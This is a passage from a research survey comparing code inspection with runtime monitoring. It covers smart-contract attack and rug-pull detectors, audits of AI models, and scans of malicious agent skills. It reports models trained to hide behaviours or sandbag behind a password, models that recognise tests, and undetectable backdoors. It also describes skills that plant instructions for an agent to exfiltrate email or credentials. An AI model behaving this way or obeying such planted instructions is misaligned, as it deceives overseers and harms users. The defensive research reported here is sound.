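LookAhead was then tested on new Ethereum contracts for about three weeks in total, in August 2024 and early 2025. It examined 23,463 contracts and flagged 129, of which 26 went on to carry out attacks. Precision fell from 93% in the laboratory to 20%. Much of the drop was due to the low base rate, since only about one contract in 900 was a confirmed attacker's. At that base rate, the laboratory error rates would give a precision of about 38%. The false-positive rate was also higher than in the laboratory, at about 0.4%. Most of the false alarms were arbitrage contracts, which profit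 from price differences between markets and, like attack contracts, use flash loans and make many token transfers.

The precision of 20% may be a slight underestimate, because 67 of the flagged contracts did nothing more in the two weeks after each test, and some may have belonged to attackers who gave up. Recall in the live test is harder to judge because nobody checked the thousands of contracts that LookAhead passed, although it had flagged all four attacks of the relevant kind that security companies reported during the period.

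A supervisor could manage to investigate 129 alarms raised over three weeks, but there is very little time to investigate each one. In July 2023 a thief took more than $3 million from a service called Conic Finance, 36 seconds after deploying the contract used in the attack. The victim's address was readable in the attacker's bytecode, and Conic had a function for shutting down the part of the service under attack, but no human could have read an alert, checked it and responded within 36 seconds.

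Ren and colleagues suggest that owners could let LookAhead pause their contracts automatically. That would have been fast enough for Conic, but false alarms would also interrupt service for honest users. The live test produced about 100 false alarms, which works out to four or five a day across Ethereum, though each would affect only the services that the flagged contract was written to call. Only 54% of the attackers' contracts revealed the victim's address in advance. For the rest, Ren and colleagues propose a shared blocklist, so that any service can refuse calls from a flagged contract.

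Attackers could respond by closing the gap between deployment and attack. A contract can carry out its attack in the same transaction that deploys it, and this happened in 37 of the 506 attacks that Ren and colleagues first collected. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues suggested that attackers had not bothered to combine the two steps because no tool could yet read a contract quickly enough to stop them. If so, the gap may shrink as such tools spread. *SEASONED* describes a detector that examines the bytecode while the deployment is still waiting in the public queue, but an attacker who deploys privately would avoid that too.

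### Code and transactions compared on rug pulls

In the attacks described so far, a thief robbed a service that somebody else had built. In a rug pull, the thieves are the people who create a new token. They attract investors, then suddenly withdraw the money, leaving them with tokens that nobody will buy. *RPHunter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested code inspection, monitoring and a combination of the two on the same set of rug pulls.

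Rug pulls usually involve a liquidity pool, a contract for exchanging the new token with an established currency. Many pools set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), so the product is 10 million. If the creator can produce another 99 million tokens from nothing and sell them to the pool, the pool will hold 100 million tokens. To keep the product at 10 million, it must then hold only 0.1 ether, so the creator receives the other 9.9.

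A real token called ZHONGHUA worked much like this. Its code let one address send any number of tokens without holding them. The creators pushed the price up to 6.5 times its starting value, then used that address to swap 990 billion tokens for 5.884 ether. The price fell by a factor of about 4,000.

Other tokens contain code that lets the creator stop investors from selling, or raise the tax on each sale. In some, the rules for transferring tokens are in a separate contract that the creator can replace. An inspector may therefore approve a harmless version before the creator replaces it with a different one, as with apps that change after review.

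But 229 of the 645 rug pulls in the study had no obvious risk in their code. In those cases the creators mainly relied on their right to withdraw the money they had first put into the pool. Honest creators have the same right, but often give it up for a time by locking the money. A code inspector cannot tell from an ordinary token contract whether its creator will lock the money.

Wu and colleagues trained one detector on bytecode. It breaks the code into blocks, marks those that match known tricks, such as a creator-controlled list of banned sellers, and learns which arrangements of blocks are typical of rug pulls. A second detector treats a token's first 500 transactions as a network of addresses and looks for signs such as a few addresses at the centre of most transfers, or sudden bursts of buying. A third combines the two. The researchers tested all three on the 645 rug pulls and 1,675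 harmless tokens.

| Evidence | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 89.1% | 92.7% | 2.7% |
| Transactions only | 80.7% | 71.7% | 12.6% |
| Both | 93.8% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

Code was considerably better than transactions for detecting rug pulls, and adding transactions to code brought a modest improvement. The combined detector also needed less history. With only the first 100 transactions, its recall was still 91.4%, whereas the recall of the detector without code fell to 66.1%. This matters because rug pulls can be very quick, and one token in the study collapsed eight minutes after deployment.

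The code detector's recall is surprisingly high, given that more than a third of the rug pulls had no obvious risk in their code. Wu and colleagues think the detector learned subtle differences between these contracts and honest ones. They may be right, since people who produce fraudulent tokens in bulk probably reuse their code. But the harmless tokens came from a different collection, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart, as malware detectors learned to recognise a particular sandbox. The researchers also left out 131 rug pulls with no published source code, which may have been harder to detect.

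The result depends on which code inspector is compared with which transaction monitor. Wu and colleagues ran several older detectors on the same tokens. CRPWarner, which applies fixed rules to code, caught 56% of the rug pulls and wrongly flagged 47% of the harmless tokens. Two detectors based on transaction statistics did much better, catching 76% and 79% with false-positive rates of about 12%. The performance gap between the old and new code inspectors is much larger than the gap between code and transactions in the new system.

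The combined detector flagged 4,801 of 9,528 tokens deployed in May 2024. The researchers checked 247 of the flagged tokens by hand and confirmed 224, a precision of 91%. That is far higher than LookAhead's precision in live use, but mainly because rug pulls are so common. Nearly half of the new tokens seem to have been fraudulent. If only 2% had been fraudulent, the detector's laboratory results would imply a precision of about 52%.

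Code should be especially informative about Ponzi schemes, because the fraud is a rule for sharing out money, which has to be in the contract. A reader can find that rule before anyone has invested, without waiting for payments to reveal the pattern. ESMA lists six studies from 2018 to 2021 on detecting such contracts automatically. The earliest, *Detecting Ponzi Schemes on Ethereum* by Chen and colleagues, used features of both the code and the contract's account. Unlike ESMA's topic model, detectors of this kind learn from examples already labelled as Ponzi schemes.

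### Regulators reading the ledger

Financial regulators normally depend on reports from the firms they supervise. With embedded supervision, a regulator instead reads the blockchain directly and automatically checks whether the market is following the rules. A regulator needs legal power to demand a conventional trading firm's code, but anyone can run a computer that keeps a full copy of Ethereum. ESMA notes that in 2022 the European Commission raised the idea of "a public observatory of DeFi activity", which would investigate services and publish warnings about them. According to ESMA, such proposals draw partly on Auer's *Embedded Supervision* (2022).

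Some rules are easy to check this way. If a lending service must hold a certain amount of collateral against its loans, the regulator can add up the collateral and the loans from the ledger at any time, without relying on anyone's financial reports.

Rules about people are much harder to check, because the ledger records addresses, not names, and anyone can create as many addresses as they like for free. In wash trading, for example, somebody buys from themselves to make an asset look popular. Every trade is on the public record, but the regulator can't tell that the buyer and seller are the same person. ESMA's webinar slides give an estimate that wash trading affected 30% of crypto-assets on one type of decentralised exchange.

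Investigators can sometimes connect an address to a person by following the money. A new address needs funds from elsewhere to pay its first fees. For 261 attackers' addresses, Zhou and colleagues found the first payment into the address, then the first payment into the address that sent it, and so on until they reached one they could identify.

About half of the trails led back to a centralised exchange, a company that holds customers' money and may have checked their identity. But most of those trails passed through other addresses, and the person who withdrew the money from the exchange may not have been the attacker. Only 33 or 40 attackers (the paper gives both figures) had taken money directly from an exchange. Another 73 had received money directly from a mixer, a service that pools many people's money so that nobody can match withdrawals to deposits.

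Identifying the culprit may not be enough either. ESMA points out that contracts operate across borders and that regulators have few ways to enforce rules on them. An app store can remove an app or close a developer's account, but a regulator that finds a fraudulent contract usually cannot turn it off.

Ren and colleagues warn that attackers could make LookAhead less likely to flag their contracts by paying for them with money from an exchange that checks identities. But the exchange would then have the attackers' names, unless they used somebody else's account.

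## What is there to inspect in an AI agent before it runs?

An inspector can read nearly everything in an AI agent except the part that chooses its actions. People or ordinary software can check the agent's code, instructions, tools and permissions, which limit what it can do. Its choices within those limits depend mainly on the weights of its AI model, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Researchers have begun to interpret the inner workings of models, but their methods still miss a lot of deliberately hidden behaviour.

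### The parts of an agent

Suppose that an online shop uses an agent to answer emails from customers who want refunds. When an email arrives, the agent goes through a cycle:

1. The orchestration code combines the shop's instructions, any saved notes about the customer, a list of available tools and the email into one long text.
2. The code sends this text to an AI model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the one that looks up orders.
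3. If the model requests a tool, the code runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply for the customer.

If the refund tool blocks any payment above $50, an inspector can confirm that by reading the tool's code. But whether the agent accepts a customer's false claim about a broken kettle depends on what the model returns, not on any line of code.

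| Part | Who can usually read it | How often it changes | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Its developer, or anyone if it is open-source | With each release | The cycle of steps and any fixed limits |
| Instructions | Whoever wrote them | With any edit, and with each new request | What the model is asked to do |
| Tools and credentials | The tools' authors and the agent's owner | When somebody adds a tool or a permission | What the agent can reach |
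| Memory | The agent's owner | Potentially after every conversation | Part of what the model receives next time |
| Weights | The company that trained the model, or anyone if it published them | With each new model | Most choices within the limits |

Outsiders can read the code of only a minority of popular agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025. Developers had published the software around the model for seven of them and kept the other 23 entirely closed.

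An agent's source code can also be long. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *SDAD* (2026), the code ran to about 512,000 lines in almost 2,000 files.

An inspection of that code would soon have needed updating. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had grown more alike between two snapshots. Codex at first relied on the operating system for safety and left the model to organise its own work. It later gained a planning mode, fixed roles for sub-agents, and a classifier that helps control permissions.

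The agent's developer often has no access to the weights. Most of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers used their own models. The shop in the example would probably rent its model too. But as Staufer and colleagues point out, an evaluator who understood a handful of models would understand an important part of almost every agent.

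An agent's instructions are easy to read, but their effects are hard to predict. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions to make its answers shorter. The line asked for at most 25 words between uses of a tool and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in a final response. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that broader testing later revealed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. Anthropic had not foreseen that the line would harm the agent's programming. It now requires every change to these instructions to pass a broad set of tests of the agent's behaviour.

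An inspection of the agent's memory goes out of date fastest. An inspector could approve the refund agent's notes on Monday morning, and by the afternoon a customer's email might have led the agent to save a false one, such as "this customer's refunds need no approval". The model would then receive that note along with the shop's genuine instructions.

Even when sessions share the same code and weights, their instructions, credentials and memory can all differ.

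### Grading autonomy from code

The main proposal for grading agents by code inspection, by Cihon and colleagues, rates five attributes of an agent. Two of them, the agent's possible actions (discussed earlier) and its environment, determine how much impact it can have. The other three concern people's oversight of it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | A fixed set of tools | Any code |
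| Environment | A closed-off part of the computer, with further restrictions | A closed-off part of the computer | The computer itself, with internet access |
| Orchestration | Steps fixed in advance | Flexible steps, up to a limit | Flexible steps without a limit |
| Human in the loop | Consults a person at every step | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults a person |
| Observability | A dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

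Each attribute corresponds to something an inspector can search for in programs built with AutoGen, the framework that Cihon and colleagues studied. For the human in the loop, it is a single setting:

```
human_input_mode = "NEVER"
```

This line puts the agent in the higher category. Replacing "NEVER" with "TERMINATE" would put it in the middle category, and replacing it with "ALWAYS" would put it in the lower one.

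An inspector has to know the framework's defaults as well as the program, because a missing line of code can determine the score. For example, an AutoGen agent is scored as able to run any code unless its developer has explicitly turned that ability off. Most developers in the study kept the defaults for human oversight. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines the agent's code to a closed-off part of the computer.

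Three researchers tried the method on ten AutoGen applications. The table shows how many applications were in each category after the raters reached a consensus, and how well their separate ratings had agreed before that.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
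| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |

The agreement statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that raters sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that matched, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match if the raters assigned the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Across all five attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial.

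The raters may have agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration, with the kappa for actions only 0.30 because most applications belonged in one category. If the separate ratings were distributed like the consensus, with 80% in the higher category and 20% in the middle one, random ratings would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.30 then corresponds to about 78% of pairs matching, compared with about 80% for orchestration by the same calculation. A more varied set of agents would show whether people can apply the actions rating consistently.

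AutoGen's setting does not always cover everything the agent can do, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework. The raters also had trouble distinguishing logs that only a programmer would consult from information that lets a user follow what the agent is doing.

Cihon and colleagues argue that inspection is cheaper than running agents, can't cause harm during the evaluation, and lets developers correct a risky design early. It could also cover many agents and versions consistently, but this has not yet been shown, since three people rated only ten applications by hand. They suggest that AI could do the grading in future.

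They concede that code doesn't show how an agent will adjust to a user's replies, what it will do when an outside service fails, or how its own actions will change the situation it faces next. Even a person in the loop may provide little oversight, since an agent might consult its user regularly while running many sub-agents that never do. It's also unclear whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous, in any useful sense, than one that asks after finishing a search.

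The method measures autonomy, not misconduct. A conversational agent that lies to customers would get the lowest rating for actions, while an honest programming agent would get the highest. Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating. If 2% of a similar population misbehaved and a supervisor flagged every agent with that rating, at most 2.5% of the flagged agents would be misbehaving. The ratings are better suited to deciding which agents need closer supervision.

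### Why weights cannot be read like source code

A programmer who wants staff to approve large refunds can write this:

```
if amount > 50:
    ask_staff()
```

A programmer can read a rule in conventional code because somebody wrote it as a rule. A model's weights come from training, which makes many small adjustments to them to improve the model's output. The model may acquire a tendency to ask before making large refunds, but it will normally depend on many weights that also affect other behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, a published model that researchers often use in audits, has about 70 billion weights. Anyone can download them, but no disassembler can turn them into readable rules.

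Researchers therefore mostly study activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. A simple classifier called a probe can learn to recognise, for example, activations that tend to accompany deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as regulation.

Methods that examine a model's activations require running the model, so they are not strictly static analysis. Like instruction-by-instruction traces of a smart contract's execution, they give much more detail than the output does, but cover only the inputs that someone tried.

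A model's activations can contain information that the model never puts into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models trained to avoid revealing a secret word. The word did not appear in their text, but another AI model, trained to answer questions about activations, recovered it from theirs. Tools of this kind can also develop blind spots.

### Auditing games

Researchers test whether such tools are useful by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for this purpose. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was given extra training not to admit it.

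The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target, and in most tests it also had one special tool. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without examining the target's internals. It used a second AI model to write the openings of many different texts, then had the target continue them outside the usual chat format.

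Tools that read or altered activations gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on targets trained more effectively not to confess. With sparse autoencoders, the auditor identified one version's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone, but two tools that used only outputs reached 15 of 16.

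The auditor was part of the problem. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help using their tools.

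Human auditors have struggled as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It could examine the models' outputs and activations but did not know how the first team had trained them.

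The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. A probe detected signs of deception in a sandbagging model, but it also reacted to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the first team had deliberately taught some of the models.

For another 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on one correct example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But training sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. This training might help a supervisor measure a model's true abilities, even though it doesn't reliably identify which models are sandbagging. The experiment had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't establish a general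 success rate.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of a model writes an explanation of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow accurate reconstruction.

Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with some odd habits, including adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation behind the habits, which was to exploit flaws in the system that had scored the model's answers during training. The model had learned about those flaws from documents describing a fictitious study.

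The auditor could talk to the model but had no access to its training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. With the new tool, it still failed at least 85% of the time on a model whose odd behaviour was already visible.

Training data may be better evidence when an auditor can get it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also let auditors search the documents from the first stage of training, which included those about the fictitious study. These auditors often found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the new tool gave them no further advantage.

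The explanations can also be used to check whether a model has recognised a test. In an evaluation of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, they showed signs of recognition in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. A supervisor who knows that an agent recognised the sandbox can give less weight to its good behaviour there.

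But the explanations sometimes include invented details. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in them and tries to confirm those themes by other methods. Producing the explanations also takes a lot of computation, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and a long transcript contains many thousands of activations.

All these audits used behaviour that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Natural behaviour might be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to conceal it, or harder, because it is less distinct from the rest of what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current tools of this kind do not clearly help automated auditors. Inspection may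 also have a permanent limit. Theoretical work such as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, someone can plant behaviour that an inspector cannot detect even with access to the weights.

### What an agent's tools can reach

Inspection is much more useful for finding out what an agent has access to than for predicting what it will do. A model can choose an unexpected sequence of tools, but each tool is usually an ordinary program.

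Scanners for ordinary software are a poor starting point for inspecting agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found that established scanners detected only 14% to 25% of flaws in the software that runs agents. Their rules mostly cover websites and similar programs, which have no equivalent of the code that saves an agent's memory or loads its skills.

Several analysers designed for agents appeared in 2026. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes one that looks for exposed credentials and unsafe tool settings. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes another that looks for loops that could repeat a costly action without limit.

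The inspector also has to check that tools match their descriptions. A model normally chooses a tool from a written description and never receives its code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast but also reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server. The paper cites research that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases among tools that use a common standard for connecting to agents. Some of these mismatches are honest mistakes.

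Tools that each seem harmless can be dangerous together. Suppose a news tool saves its secret access key in memory that all the tools share, and a second tool copies everything in that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. That server then receives a key it should never have had.

ACaM, the analyser that Santra and colleagues built, looks for such paths in an agent's source code. It identifies the tools and every channel through which they pass data, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It labels each channel as public, internal or secret, then traces secret data from one tool to the next. An AI model helps assign the labels, but it can only make a label more secret, so its mistakes may cause false alarms but cannot remove a secret label that the fixed rules have assigned.

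ACaM identified the tools' capabilities with an average F1 score of 0.983 on 24 real agents that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers also planted dangerous paths and scored how well different methods reconstructed them. ACaM scored 0.980, the best method that relied on an AI model alone scored 0.903, and conventional static analysis scored at most 0.342.

They then ran ACaM on 43 real agents without planting anything. It found 123 paths that could expose credentials or let someone run code, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed. They built working attacks for ten of the more serious findings. These results concern what the agents could do and are not evidence that any had ever leaked a password.

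ACaM needs Python source code. It cannot analyse a tool that runs on someone else's server, and it may fail on code that its author has disguised. It then returns "unknown", and a cautious supervisor can refuse to connect the tool.

Once an inspector knows what an agent can reach, its owner can restrict that access. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes standards that an organisation writes into the agent's instructions, which only document an intention, from those it writes into centrally managed settings, which act as a control. The model might ignore the shop's instruction to "never refund more than $50", or a customer might persuade it to make an exception. But if the refund tool rejects larger payments and the agent has no other access to the shop's money, a larger refund can't go through, whatever the model decides.

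The inspector should still check what the limit covers. An agent that can refund $50 to each of 10,000 customers could lose the shop half a million dollars without exceeding the limit.

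## What happened when add-ons for AI agents were scanned and then run?

Researchers have found malicious add-ons for AI agents both by scanning their files and by running them, but the two methods mostly flag different add-ons. Scanning flags many more suspected threats, and most of its warnings are likely to be wrong. If about one add-on in 600 is malicious, less than 1% of the warnings from the scanner with the highest recall in the largest test would be correct. Running the flagged add-ons helps separate correct warnings from false ones, although a short test run exercises only a small part of what an add-on can do.

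### How a text file can do harm

An agent skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent reads and follows. The main file, SKILL.md, is a text file. A shop's refund agent might have one skill that explains how to write a polite refusal and another with a script for converting currencies. When a request matches a skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and runs any scripts they call for.

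*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.6 million skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and over 64,000 on another, ClawHub. Installing a skill usually takes one step, and the skill then runs with the user's full privileges, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One email skill in that paper's collection contained an instruction for the agent to copy every message to an outside address without telling the user. An agent might obey that instruction, though a person who read it would ignore it. A scanner that checked only the skill's scripts would find nothing wrong.

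*SkillsMetric* (2026) attributes this weakness to the agent's inability to tell a skill's instructions from its user's wishes.

Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills they confirmed, and 532 of them (84%) were in SKILL.md. Persuasion accounts for a smaller share, because SKILL.md can also contain commands for the agent to run. The researchers class about a third of the elements as attacks through instructions.

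Sometimes no single file looks harmful. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for solving connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, its settings add the user's cloud password file to the report, and its script uploads the result. Real troubleshooting tools also collect and upload files, so an inspector has to follow the password file through all three parts to recognise the theft.

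### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, which list skills published elsewhere without vetting them. They first searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting secret keys or downloading and running outside code. They also had an AI model, GPT-5.2, read the instructions, because their wording varies too much for fixed patterns alone.

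They then ran each suspect for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys. GPT-5.2 wrote requests to suit each skill. A skill went on to human review if it did something like sending the fake keys to an outside server. Two researchers separately examined the logs and code, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious.

| Stage | Skills left | Share kept from the previous stage |
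|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 18% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 21% |

The registries later removed all 157. Only 3.7% of the suspects from the file search were confirmed, so running them saved the reviewers a lot of reading. Most of the 605 skills the reviewers rejected were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, which handle the same sensitive data as malware.

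The weakness of this design is that the other 94,093 skills never reached the sandbox stage. If one in 600 of them was malicious, the file search missed about as many malicious skills as the whole process confirmed. Liu and colleagues read and ran 150 of these skills to build a set of harmless examples, but at that rate a sample of 150 could easily contain no malicious skills.

The sandbox stage missed some malicious skills too. The researchers reread 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and judged that 93% contained triggers that the 60-second test had not set off. If that sample was representative and all the skills with such triggers were malicious, there would be nearly 4,000 more malicious skills, or about 4% of the whole collection. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that most of the 605 rejected skills were legitimate, and an untriggered condition does not prove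 malice. It is safest to treat the 157 confirmed malicious skills as a minimum.

A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills. Its skills imitated well-known brands and shared 26 identical lines, so anyone who had found one could have found the rest by comparing text, as Google could have done with many Chrome extensions. The other skills were more varied. Sixteen of the 157 tried to override the agent's instructions without downloading and running outside code. Liu and colleagues argue that a monitor for code execution would miss such attacks, while a tool that looks only for manipulative language would miss the mass-produced brand imitations.

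They recommend comparing what a skill does with its description. Of the 157 skills, 115 had at least one ability that their public descriptions did not indicate, most often contacting an undisclosed server. The comparison uses both static inspection and observed behaviour, because the description can be read in the text but the contact may appear only in a trace of the skill running.

### Running skills without screening them first

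In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey and colleagues avoided the problem of unexamined skills by running all but three of the 6,309 listings they collected from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026, whether or not the files looked suspicious. They left out of their sample the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and the ones that hardly anybody uses.

An AI model read every file in each skill. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the skill once in a sandbox, and in most cases Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from a different company, judged the trace. The researchers recorded both threats, meaning evidence that the skill's author meant harm, and risky exposure, meaning how much damage the skill's access could lead to, whatever its author intended.

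| Flagged by | Threat | Risky exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |

Static analysis flagged 303 of the 336 suspected threats, and running the skills flagged 44. Both methods flagged 11 of the threats, compared with about two expected if they had flagged skills independently, but only one method flagged most of the suspects. For risky exposure, the overlap was 978, compared with about 700 expected by chance.

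Human review was unfinished and most of the threat flags are unconfirmed, so the figures do not show that static analysis caught seven times as many malicious skills. Pandey and colleagues give no precision for either method. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published tools for attacking computers, which security professionals may use legitimately. The test runs produced only three kinds of threat warning, and the researchers already knew that two of them caused false alarms.

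The evidence is better for the skills judged harmless. Reviewers read 140 of these in full and found no missed threats, which puts the true share of missed threats below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. A share just under that limit would still mean about 125 missed threats among the 5,971 listings judged harmless.

The two methods tended to find different kinds of risk. Static analysis reported unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while the test runs reported them in only one. These components are visible in the files even if the agent never uses them. The test runs more often found harm that could spread beyond the part of the system where it began (730 listings against 526), because that spread depends on how the parts interact.

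The largest gap was between what skills can do and what they were seen doing. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and an agent with access to one can do almost anything its user can do on the computer. Half of the listings contained evidence that they could use a shell. Pandey and colleagues saw a shell used in 518 test runs, about one in twelve.

One session follows only a few of the paths through a skill. In one group of listings, a set-up script was written to make lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but the test agent never ran it because no other file mentioned it. Even the figure of one in twelve may be a poor measure of what the skills themselves do. The researchers also made comparison runs for a smaller group, and shell use appeared in the comparison run for every listing, so the agent may have been using a shell for its own purposes.

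### Declarations that restrict nothing

Reviewers cannot rely on an author's declaration to learn what a skill can reach, as they might with a phone app's permissions. The closest thing to a permission list in SKILL.md names tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. It does not block other tools, nobody checks it against the rest of the package, and authors cannot use it to declare access to passwords.

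Pandey and colleagues could read this part of the file in 6,061 listings, and only 770 declared anything. Of those:

- 300 only understated what their files could do
- 147 only overstated it
- 157 understated one ability and overstated another
- 166 were accurate

So 457 of the 770 (59%) understated at least one ability. Undeclared abilities also appeared in the test runs. The researchers saw 91 of the skills that declared abilities use one that the list can describe, and 54 of those 91 used one they had not declared.

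If a skill's tool list omits a tool the skill uses, the list misleads a reviewer, but the agent still has to ask before using that tool. Listing a tool the skill does not need removes this safeguard, because the agent no longer asks before using it.

A marketplace therefore has to work out a skill's abilities from its files. Some combinations of abilities are rare enough for people to check by hand, such as the 397 listings that could both read passwords or keys and send data over the network. These listings are not necessarily malicious, but a reviewer could start with them. Searching only for bad intent would miss most of the powerful skills, since 1,306 of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure were judged harmless.

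There is reason for caution about all of these numbers. When the researchers scanned 89 listings again, they got the same verdict 84% of the time. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, the company that built and runs the scanner. As they acknowledge, no outside group has evaluated the scanner, and they have not published its instructions or its verdicts on individual skills.

### Scanners tested on known examples

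Neither study could measure recall properly, because nobody knew in advance which skills were malicious. Guo and colleagues built a labelled collection of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones.

The researchers gathered 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. An AI model wrote the other 3,214. They kept an AI-written skill only if an agent in a sandbox carried out the intended harm, or recognised the malicious instruction and refused it. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's checks.

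The researchers tried 12 scanner configurations, all of which judge a skill from its files. The results therefore compare different ways of reading skills and give no direct evidence about running them. Five of the configurations show the range:

| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills | Recall, 703 real malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (with a language model) | 98.4% | 937 | at least 92% |
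| Cisco (with a language model) | 92.7% | 1,465 | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 74.0% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 87.9% |

(The first figure in the last column follows from Sentry's results on the four commonest kinds of attack.)

Using a language model made a big difference. Without one, Sentry's recall was 28.7%, and it raised 548 false alarms. The model can check whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose, but a legitimate skill may also install software or ask for a password, which leads to false alarms. VirusTotal uses about seventy antivirus products, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). These products rarely flag anything without a recognisable sign of malware.

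VirusTotal came ninth out of 12 on recall in the full test, yet it overtook AI-Infra-Guard on the real skills. The reason is that the real skills were so alike. In 609 of the 703, the aim was to get a malicious program installed, and two accounts had published 569 of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered a malicious program, but only about 14% of the other 94. A detector's overall recall is the average of its recall on each kind of attack, weighted by how common each kind is:

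overall recall = (609/703) × 99.3% + (94/703) × 14% ≈ 88%

In the full test, most of the weight fell on attacks that VirusTotal handles badly.

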